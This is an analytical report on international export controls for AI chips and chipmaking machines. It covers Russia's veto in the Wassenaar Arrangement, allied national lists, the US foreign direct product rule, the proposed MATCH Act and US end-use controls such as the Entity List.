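Nuclear entries go out of date far more slowly, because their parameters follow from the physics of making a bomb. The EU's list includes the NSG entry for frequency changers, the inverters that Pakistan bought in the 1970s. The entry covers models that operate at 600 hertz or more, deliver at least 40 volt-amperes and hold their frequency to within 0.2 per cent. Commercial motor drives have improved greatly since then, but a centrifuge of the 1970s design would need the same supply today. The entry for mass spectrometers, which measure the composition of a sample,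 starts at 230 atomic mass units because the main isotopes of uranium weigh 235 and 238.

AI chips have no comparable constant. The TPP of Nvidia's leading data-centre chip rose from 4,992 in 2020 to about 36,000 in 2024. It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. A government that wants to keep a rival a fixed distance behind should raise it as the best chips improve. A government that wants to prevent a particular dangerous use of AI may have to lower it, because better algorithms let developers do the same thing with less computing power.

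Supporters of a regime entry can reply that members could revise the number every year, and a consensus body could probably agree to regular increases. Wassenaar's members changed the whole formula in 2005 and have raised the APP threshold more than ninetyfold since. Those increases loosened the controls, so exporters in every member state stood to gain, and raising a frontier threshold each year would be the same kind of decision. To answer the H800, however, BIS had to bring under control a product that a company was already selling. In a regime, the seller's government could have blocked that change.

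Wassenaar's schedule also delays controls, because its members approve list changes at a plenary each December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) applied the December 2016 changes to the US list the following August. The December 2024 changes took eleven months to reach the EU list. If a company released a redesigned chip in January, most members therefore could not control it through the regime until late the following year, even if no member objected.

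Members could avoid renegotiating a TPP threshold every year by agreeing in advance on a schedule for raising it. BIS has already written such a schedule into its foundry rule, which raises the 30-billion-transistor limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. But a schedule can only account for steady growth in whatever the members chose to measure. It would not have helped with the H20, which stayed under the TPP threshold and compensated with faster memory. To control a chip like that, members would have to change the measure, which in Wassenaar would require Russia's agreement.

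## What has Russia's veto done to the Wassenaar Arrangement?

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used its veto to keep several new technologies off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Members still revise entries every year, and they added new ones as recently as December 2024. But the proposals that reportedly failed were in fields such as quantum computing and semiconductors, where the United States and its allies most want controls and where any entry for AI chips would belong.

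### Why no one can overrule Russia

Officials from Wassenaar's 42 participating states meet several times a year, usually in Vienna, and settle changes to the control lists each December. They decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any member can veto a change. The same rule prevents Russia from removing or loosening an existing entry unless the other 41 members agree.

The other members cannot expel Russia either. The founding documents set out how a state joins but contain no procedure for removing one, and adding one would take consensus, including Russia's agreement. Casey (2023) points out in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, that Wassenaar is open to almost any state that meets its criteria and that the existing members accept, so its members include governments with conflicting security goals.

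In December 2021, two months before the invasion, members including Russia agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* records that they also added two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond. Reaching consensus had been slow and awkward for 25 years, but members could still agree on controls like these while Russia was willing to cooperate.

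### What Russia has blocked

The arrangement publishes what its members adopt and keeps the rest confidential, so the evidence on blocked proposals is second-hand. The best evidence concerns quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau, citing public remarks by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, report that Russia blocked US proposals in this field. Estevez was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to blame Russia, since the United States was defending controls it had adopted outside the regime.

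The early evidence about the veto's effect on chipmaking equipment controls is only a forecast. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would propose a Wassenaar control on machines for making advanced semiconductors, modelled on its own national control. The Dutch trade minister warned at the time that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal.

Later accounts are firmer but less specific. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI write that members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, and that governments nationally adopted controls members had discussed on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, attributes the failure of several additions directly to a Russian veto. "Semiconductors" could mean processors or the machines that make them, and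 neither account specifies whether any member proposed an entry for AI processors, so Russia may never have had the chance to block one.

Russia's veto has not blocked every new control in a field. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members adopted a control on technologies for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance additive manufacturing, so Russia accepted at least this control on 3D printing, even if it refused others.

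### What members still agree on

The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* summarises an analysis by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies, which traces today's quantum controls to the "collapse of consensus" in Wassenaar. That description is too strong for the lists as a whole, though it may be fair for quantum technology. The table compares the 2024 and 2025 results with those in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023).

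| Plenary | New controls | Some of the entries revised or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers; lasers; satellite-navigation jammers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics; sonar; encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal alloy powders | Directed-energy weapons; coated wafers for chipmaking |
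| 2025 | **None reported** | Lasers; imaging sensors and cameras; seabed surveying equipment; parachutes; ceramic composites |

Some of these controls are significant. It is not clear why Russia accepted new controls on submarine motors but refused them on quantum technology. The 2022 change to the computer entry was probably the increase in the threshold to 70 weighted teraflops. If so, Russia's agreement is easier to explain, because the increase loosened the control.

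The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 was the first since the invasion for which the chair reported no new controls. The Japanese chair listed only revisions and a few removals. This doesn't establish a decline, because it is only one year, the chairs' statements give examples rather than full lists, and a revision can widen an entry.

Members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair, and to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. The arrangement had published no outcome by 5 December. The chair issued a statement on the final day of each of the previous four plenaries, so the meeting had most likely not yet finished.

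### Regimes with and without Russia

Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), where it has obstructed routine business as well as new controls. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia seemed willing to accept only a few states as chairs of the three regimes. Other states volunteered but could not get consensus. Brazil chaired the NSG and the MTCR at the same time, and by the end of 2023 MTCR members had apparently not agreed on its successor. Wassenaar has done somewhat better at choosing chairs. Its last three plenary chairs were Italy, Japan and South Korea, all of which have imposed sanctions on Russia.

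NSG members nevertheless added new ways of producing heavy water to the Trigger List in July 2023. Some reactors use heavy water, and it can help a state make plutonium. Members also changed the diameters in the dual-use entry for composite tubes to match those of controlled centrifuges. One plausible reason Russia agreed is that, as a nuclear-weapon state and a major exporter of reactors, it gains when other countries find it harder to build a bomb. It gains nothing from a shared definition of quantum computers or chipmaking machines that other Wassenaar members would use mainly to deny them to Russia and its partners. If so, AI chips are among the items on which Russia is least likely to compromise.

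The Australia Group, which Russia does not belong to, has updated its lists more easily. It can also be much franker. In June 2026 its chair published a statement that no regime with Russia in it could have agreed to publish. The statement reported concern among participants about chemical and biological weapons proliferation by Russia, Iran and North Korea, and about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

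It is harder to tell how much of the Australia Group's better record comes from Russia's absence, because the group can also approve changes between meetings and a chemical is easier to define than a computer. Its updates are also often modest. In 2023, for example, it added one precursor and set a minimum detection limit in its entry on toxic gas monitors. Members discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence at the 2026 plenary, but the chair reported no control on it. Without Russia, Wassenaar would probably agree on more than it does now but still struggle to define fast-changing technology.

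### Delays that have little to do with Russia

Wassenaar's yearly calendar delays controls even when every member agrees. The changes agreed in December 2022 took effect in the United States only on 18 October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual Use Export Controls Updated*. BIS can move faster. In one case, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’*, a law firm's note, BIS published the controls on emerging technologies early and left the rest for later.

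Technical discussions before a decision can take longer than the legal work that follows. By the end of 2023, members had been discussing some emerging technologies for several years without agreeing on controls. Brockmann and Héau attribute this partly to geopolitics and partly to the pace of change, which can make parts of a draft outdated before members accept it.

Admitting a new member also requires consensus, and Wassenaar has admitted no one since India in 2017. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago and considers that it meets all the formal conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a repost of reporting by Radio Free Europe, quotes a document in which the Montenegrin government accuses Russia of obstructing new members "for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to the broadcaster's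 questions. The European Commission has written that one participating state, which it did not name, is blocking Albania's accession.

Russia is probably not the only obstacle to new members joining Wassenaar, since the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has admitted no member since 2018 either. Still, if Singapore or Malaysia applied to join Wassenaar, perhaps to reassure Washington about the chips that pass through its ports, it would need the approval of Russia, which is itself a target of US chip rules.

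### The United States steps back

Bromley and Maletta judge that the United States was the leading member of the regimes until recently. In 2025 it began to lose interest. On 27 March Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told staff at a closed meeting that the agency should devote fewer resources to organisations such as Wassenaar and more to competition with China. He called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant", according to *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) in Export Compliance Daily, which obtained a recording.

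At the same meeting, a BIS official said the agency had recently paused approvals of staff travel to Wassenaar and the other regimes. Kessler answered that he was reviewing whether the trips were a good use of money and had not officially rejected any request. In June 2026, Bromley and Maletta described reported restrictions on travel to Wassenaar meetings and a sharp reduction in staff-level contact with foreign governments.

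Russia's veto is only part of the reason this administration has turned away from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Kessler was just as impatient with the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and with the idea of long talks with Japan, and Russia has no say in either. He estimated the US technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and was unwilling to spend 12 of those months negotiating. He preferred to decide which controls Washington wanted its allies to impose and then press them to comply. Expelling Russia, even if it were possible, would therefore not be enough to bring the administration back to Wassenaar.

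The change has critics. After Kessler's remarks, Representative Gregory Meeks and other Democrats quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025) called for more cooperation with partners on export controls. Two years earlier, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, had recommended almost the opposite of the change. In *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf* (2023), he urged Congress to create a senior post for someone to do the "hard, time-consuming work with the allies" full time.

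Thibault Denamiel, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubted that the administration would abandon every partnership. He told Export Compliance Manager (*Mixed messaging or mission pivot?*, 2025) that a smaller State Department forum of like-minded countries had become increasingly important because its members could discuss both Russia and China without a Russian delegation present.

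It is too early to tell how the American withdrawal has affected the lists. The December 2025 plenary, the first after the travel pause, was also the first in this period to report no new controls, but a Russian veto or a lack of ready proposals could explain that equally well.

### Should China join?

China makes many of the goods on Wassenaar's lists but is not a member, which weakens the controls. A member's refusal to export achieves less if the buyer can turn to a Chinese supplier. Members also consider whether an item is available from non-members when they decide whether to keep it on a list, so Chinese production can lead members to remove items even though China has no vote.

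Sources disagree about whether China has ever applied to join Wassenaar. Bromley and Maletta include it among the regimes to which China applied in the 2000s, but a diplomatic source in Vienna told the *South China Morning Post* in 2026 that China had "never actually applied". The diplomat's version looks more likely. The newspaper also cites a 2015 report in which Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation, judged that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the MTCR admitted it. China applied to the MTCR in 2004, but the members have never admitted it.

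Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review China's applications, though they acknowledge that this would be very difficult at present. They hope that small steps towards inclusion might encourage China to give up national controls that go beyond the regimes' lists, such as those on critical minerals. The idea has some basis, since China already takes some of its controls, including some on drones, from Wassenaar's list, and it held five rounds of talks with the arrangement up to 2008.

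For controls on AI chips, however, Chinese membership would make matters worse. It would give China, the main target of those controls, a veto that no one could later take away. Members also exchange reports on sales and refusals involving countries outside the arrangement, so this reporting would no longer cover refused sales to China. The United States or Japan could block China's admission by withholding consent, and probably would.

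China may not want to join on the existing terms anyway. Its foreign ministry complained in 2022 that certain countries were trying to turn the regimes into a new CoCom. China has also argued its case at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a third resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2024. SIPRI's yearbook chapter on that year, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, treats the resolution as evidence that many states are critical of the regimes and of national export controls.

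Russia's veto is not the only obstacle to a common Wassenaar policy on chips for China. The other members might not all have united against China even if Russia had never joined. In 2000 William Reinsch, then the US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that some members wanted China to join and that the most advanced economies saw it as a market rather than a threat. Attitudes have hardened since then.

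### Is the arrangement still worth keeping?

Many US officials and researchers want a new regime to replace or supplement Wassenaar. Brockmann and Héau object that these critics tend to judge Wassenaar by the needs of geopolitical competition, when its purpose is international stability. The objection is fair, since Wassenaar's founding documents rule out targeting any state. But it offers little to a government that wants to keep AI chips from China, because competition with China is a large part of its reason for wanting controls.

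SIPRI's researchers are more convincing about what the arrangement still does. Members and many non-members use its lists as the reference for their own. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, calls the lists a public good, and his *General Debate Statement* (2026) reports regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the membership. Officials also still work out controls together in Vienna, and when Russia refuses one, a growing number of states adopt it anyway. Their national rules are more likely to be compatible because their technical experts have already argued over the definitions. The benefit for AI chips is less certain, since the EU's formula follows the published US rule so closely that the EU could have written it without the Vienna talks.

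Bromley and Maletta also argue that the lack of support for proposed alternatives shows that the regimes play a unique role. This argument is less convincing, because governments may simply find it hard to build a new institution, particularly when the largest potential sponsor has lost patience with institutions of this kind.

Even if Wassenaar's members agreed to add an item to the control list, the exporting country's government would still decide whether to allow each sale. In 2018 China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was already on Wassenaar's list, but the Dutch government could still have approved the export, and US officials reportedly campaigned to persuade it not to.

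The incubator also has a narrower reach than the published lists, because Wassenaar's list does not change when members adopt a blocked control nationally. A transit hub that copied the list after the December 2025 plenary would get the latest entry on parachutes and paragliders, but not the controls on quantum computers that Russia had blocked.

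## Can national lists and small coalitions do the job instead?

National lists and small coalitions can do part of the job. Since 2023 the United States and its allies have used them to control quantum computers and chipmaking machines without waiting for Russia's agreement. But the United States controls most finished AI chips alone, by claiming authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It needs allies mainly to keep China from buying the machines to make its own chips.

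### Three versions of "Wassenaar minus one"

"Wassenaar minus one" is the usual name for cooperation among Wassenaar's members without Russia. US and EU officials discussed it at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three ways to do it: expel Russia, found a new regime, or have each government adopt matching controls under its own law.

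Expelling Russia from Wassenaar would require Russia's own consent, and campaigning for it could alienate other members, so the regime might lose several countries instead of one. A new regime would not need Russia, but many countries base their national law on Wassenaar's list and would have to rewrite that law or run two lists side by side. European governments also feared that a new group would openly target China and put their trade at risk.

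Matching controls, also called plurilateral controls, avoided most of these problems. No government had to sign a founding document or name an adversary, and each could join the controls on quantum computers without joining those on other items. This is probably why the third route prevailed, although governments never formally chose it and just began publishing lists.

### The national lists of 2024 and the EU's common list

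The table gives the main changes in CSIS's timeline for 2024.

| Date | Government | New or stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
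| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

These governments were quite open about their reasons. Japan wanted to supplement Wassenaar, and Britain to address weaknesses in the multilateral system.

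Separate national lists created a new problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, gave this as a reason for a single set of EU controls. The Commission's September 2024 update did not go beyond the regimes' lists, but its September 2025 update set common EU controls on items the regimes had not agreed on, including the EU's first entry for AI chips. Earlier that year, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export control law, had concluded that the EU could not require its members to control semiconductor technology.

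### How the US licence exception works

On 6 September 2024, BIS tightened its own list and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. Suppose an American company wants to sell a quantum computing component to a customer in Japan. The component is on the US list, so the company would normally need a licence, but it can ship without one if BIS has recognised Japan's control on that component as equivalent. The company would still need a licence for a chipmaking tool on the US list that Japan doesn't control.

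BIS gives up little by waiving the licence, since a Japanese buyer would need the Japanese government's permission to re-export the component to a third country. Japan gets easier access to American technology. The arrangement needs no consensus, because a government that fails to match a control loses the waiver for that item without holding up anyone else.

Eleven countries qualified at the start, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country was eligible for each. This kind of licensing falls short of a multilateral regime, although CSIS reports that experts see it as one in all but name and as the future of export controls. Two governments with matching lists can still disagree about whether to grant a licence for the same machine, and BIS alone decides which countries' controls count as equivalent.

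The US controls that came with the exception cover quantum computing, additive manufacturing, and the equipment and know-how for making advanced chips. They don't cover Nvidia's processors, so the arrangement isn't a coalition on AI chips either. The EU's 2025 control-list entry is the clearest case of allies adopting a control on finished AI chips.

### How the United States controls chips made in Taiwan

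Allies have had less reason to list AI chips because the United States already claims jurisdiction over nearly all of them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad as if they were American exports. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan.

1. BIS considers how TSMC would make the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is. TSMC's advanced factories use American machines, so the chip qualifies.
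2. BIS considers what the chip is. A TPP of 6,000 is above the 4,800 threshold in entry 3A090.
3. BIS considers where the chip is going, which in this case is China.
4. Since the chip meets all three conditions, it falls under the Export Administration Regulations. TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send it from Taiwan to China, although the chip never enters the United States.

These controls do not require the Taiwanese government's agreement. TSMC complies because BIS can penalise it and because it could not easily run its factories without American equipment and software. The controls can cover Nvidia's chips for the same reasons, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they can go to customers elsewhere in Asia without passing through an American port.

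BIS has kept widening the rule. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin integrated circuits, and it counted a circuit as US-origin if American machines had helped to make it. According to CSIS's survey, that definition effectively includes every chip in the world. The change also covered machines and high-bandwidth memory shipped from South Korea, which could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

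The rule binds companies but gives BIS no power over foreign officials. A customs officer in Taipei or Rotterdam enforces local law. If a shipment breaks only an American rule, the officer may have no legal ground to stop it and no particular reason to look for it. BIS can punish the exporter afterwards if it learns what happened and if the exporter has something to lose in the United States, which a small trading company that closes after one deal may not.

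Allies also resent the rule, and using it more often increases their resentment. Each extension gives their companies another reason to look for suppliers outside American jurisdiction, although there are few for advanced chips.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

Chipmaking machines are harder for Washington to control alone, because some of the most important ones come from foreign companies with their own technology. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Japanese firms such as Nikon and Canon make lithography equipment too. After the US controls of October 2022, American toolmakers lost Chinese sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make.

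The three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023. The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March. Japan's controls, on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Both governments used existing law. Japan relied on its 1949 foreign trade act, and the Netherlands on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security.

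The six-month delay was short by Wassenaar's standards, but Chinese chipmakers used it to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited in CSIS's survey, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It would not name forbidden buyers, as the US Entity List does, or restrict sales to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, so its officials could approve sales that American officials would almost always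 refuse.

### What allied law allows

The table summarises CSIS's survey, which compares American law with the law in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU as a whole.

| Power | United States | EU and its members | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| List items outside the regimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes, through the Entity List | **Only through sanctions** | **Partial:** narrower than the US list |
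| Control unlisted items by their use | Weapons, and advanced chipmaking in China | Mainly weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Control citizens' services | Weapons, which BIS reads as including advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Control goods made abroad | Yes | **No meaningful equivalent** | **No meaningful equivalent** |

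If a country's export controls don't cover goods made abroad, its companies can avoid the controls by moving production. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan's rule did not cover goods made there. A Dutch or Japanese tool company could in principle do the same, though moving a lithography business would be much harder than moving a chemical plant.

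In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each imposed controls on items that Wassenaar does not list, although another CSIS paper, *New Momentum, Old Problems*, says they cannot legally do so unilaterally. The paper is more persuasive on the politics. ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, and any further restriction needs support from parliaments that are now angry with Washington over tariffs and other matters. The allies could already list finished AI chips if they wanted to, but copying the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule would probably take new legislation.

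### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress would give the allies a deadline to adopt equivalent export controls. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's legislative tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original version would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. It would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted and set the allies' deadline at 150 days.

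The bill's sponsor offered a revised text in committee, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with a more elaborate procedure. US agencies would have 90 days to identify the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the machines that China cannot make itself at comparable quality and volume. They would start negotiating with allied governments at once. After 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, they would have to either certify that every allied supplier had matched the US controls or give Congress a list of those that had not.

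The Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to machines from the countries on that list, including by restricting the US components inside them. It would also require licences for servicing machines already installed in the Chinese factories, which matters because lithography machines need constant maintenance. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the department could lift its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally weakened its policy. The act would expire after five years.

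Supporters see the bill as the missing half of the 2023 deal. In *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill and argues that it closes the gap between American and allied controls. After three years of quiet diplomacy, the allies have narrowed that gap but not closed it.

Opponents expect China to retaliate against the Netherlands and to speed up work on its own machines. According to CSIS's paper, the two main Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, also depend on ASML, so a sudden cut-off could worsen a worldwide memory shortage. The paper also expresses doubt that BIS, which has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements, could still conduct the negotiations the bill calls for. If it can't, the diplomatic phase could easily become just a waiting period before the American controls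 take effect.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. On 27 November, Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that lawmakers were negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence policy bill. Her article still gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, so it is unclear which version might pass.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if it did, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". By 5 December the Dutch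 prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

All this opposition comes from governments that have mostly gone along with American policy. The Netherlands criticised the US restrictions in 2023, adopted its own anyway and has tightened them several times since. The threat may still produce matching rules, but a government that gives in to it has less reason to enforce them vigorously.

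### Pax Silica

The US State Department has meanwhile built a larger and much looser group called Pax Silica for the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. It began with a summit on 12 December 2025, and ten more countries signed its declaration on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission also signed for the EU. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, said in an interview that month that it had 24 member countries (Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026).

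On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, the UAE and Qatar. The governments proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience.

The membership fits the chip trade better than any regime's in one respect. Many chips pass through Singapore and the UAE, which signed in San Francisco but belong to none of the four regimes. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia did not sign.

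Pax Silica, however, is not an export control group. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the original declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Members have no common control list and no duty to refuse sales to anyone. The nearest thing to enforcement is a planned cargo-checking system in Panama, on which the State Department proposed spending up to $50 million. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. Pax Silica could perhaps become a forum for negotiating chip controls, since the right officials now meet, but its members joined for investment and secure supplies, and some might leave if it became a way to police their trade.

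### What governments gain and lose outside the regimes

The main advantage of national lists and small coalitions is speed. Adding a technology to Wassenaar's list can take three years, while the Netherlands went from an announcement to a working control in six months and BIS can act within days. A small group can also write better definitions, because the few countries that make advanced chips and machines have the engineers who understand them.

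National lists leave exporters with a patchwork of rules. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock in Wassenaar had led to more uncoordinated national decisions. Smaller companies have the most trouble because they seldom employ anyone to work out which version of a control applies in each country. The EU's common list has reduced the problem within Europe, but a chip with a TPP of 5,000 still needs a licence under the US entry and not under the European one.

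Legitimacy is harder to measure, but it affects which lists governments are willing to adopt. Wassenaar's list names no target country, and the regime's members include India and Turkey, so a government in Southeast Asia can adopt the list as an international standard. Copying an American list would look like taking sides against China, which is often that government's largest trading partner. The EU list may avoid this problem. Many countries already use it as a model because it combines all four regimes' lists, and a country that copies the 2025 version in full will also adopt the European entry for AI chips, perhaps without much debate.

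The loss of shared information may matter most for enforcement. Wassenaar members do share reports of refused licences, though the reports are weak and cover only items on Wassenaar's lists. If the Dutch government refuses a licence for a machine that only its national list covers, no Wassenaar rule requires it to inform Japan. Governments can exchange such information bilaterally, and close allies presumably do. But AI chip smugglers look for countries outside that group, and the foreign direct product rule gives the US government no right to information that customs officers in Singapore or Malaysia hold about a buyer.

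## How do controls on end use and end users work for AI chips?

Controls on end use and end users require a licence based on what a buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is, regardless of the item's technical properties. Governments created them to stop weapons programmes from buying goods that the control lists missed. The United States has used them to cover chips that fall outside its control list, to bar particular Chinese companies and, since November 2026, to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. They work reasonably well when officials can name the user, but much less well when an exporter has to guess what a customer will compute.

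### Where catch-all controls came from

In December 1990, as it became clear that Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes partly with unlisted goods, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The rules that followed in 1991 required a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knew they were going to a chemical, biological or missile programme of concern, or if the Commerce Department told the exporter that they might be. The United States already had a similar rule for nuclear programmes.

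The European Union put a catch-all control in Article 4 of its first dual-use regulation in 1994, where it has stayed through every revision. The Australia Group followed in 2002, the MTCR in 2003 and the NSG in 2004. Wassenaar's version, adopted in 2003, is the narrowest. It covers unlisted items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and applies only once a government has informed the exporter.

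All of these controls depend on a link to weapons or armed forces, so none would cover a Chinese company that wants to train a commercial chatbot. A government that wants to restrict AI chips with a catch-all must therefore show a military connection or define a new forbidden use, and the United States has tried both.

### Knowing, suspecting and being told

A catch-all control can apply when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, has reason to suspect one, or has been told of one by its government. Under the EU's Article 4, an exporter that knows of such a use must notify its national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

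US rules put more of the burden on the exporter, which must apply for a licence itself. They also define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them. A sales manager is therefore not protected by telling staff not to ask where the servers are going.

Suppose a server company receives an order for 200 AI chips. If the buyer's website lists a missile institute among its clients, the company knows enough to need a licence. If the buyer is a two-month-old trading firm that wants delivery to a freight forwarder, the company has good reason to be suspicious, but it may not know whether the chips are going to a weapons laboratory, a video-game studio or a reseller. A traditional catch-all control applies only if the exporter at least suspects a particular use, and an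 order for chips seldom gives grounds for that suspicion.

### The letters to Nvidia

The government can write to an exporter to say that it needs a licence, so that the exporter doesn't have to guess. On 26 August 2022, US officials informed Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. They cited the risk that the chips would reach military users. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that it could lose about $400 million in quarterly sales. BIS published its first general rule on AI chips six weeks after the letter.

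Officials used the same method for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit below the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 they told the company that exports to China needed a licence, this time because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data with other chips. BIS thus used a letter to control features that its published thresholds did not cover. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

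Officials can issue a letter quickly, without agreement from allies or a published regulation. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so Nvidia's competitor AMD needed its own. Both letters involved little judgement about individual buyers. Officials used a power meant for suspicious transactions to cover every customer in China, so in practice each letter worked like a control-list entry that applied to only one manufacturer.

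### Named companies and their subsidiaries

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An exporter doesn't have to work out what a listed company will do with a chip, because BIS has already made that judgement. The list began in 1997 with organisations linked to weapons programmes and has since grown far beyond them. BIS added the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs.

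A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the Entity List's requirements to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies, according to International Trade Insights (2025), a law firm's blog. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a chip distributor and another owns 20 per cent, the rule covers the distributor even if BIS has never named it.

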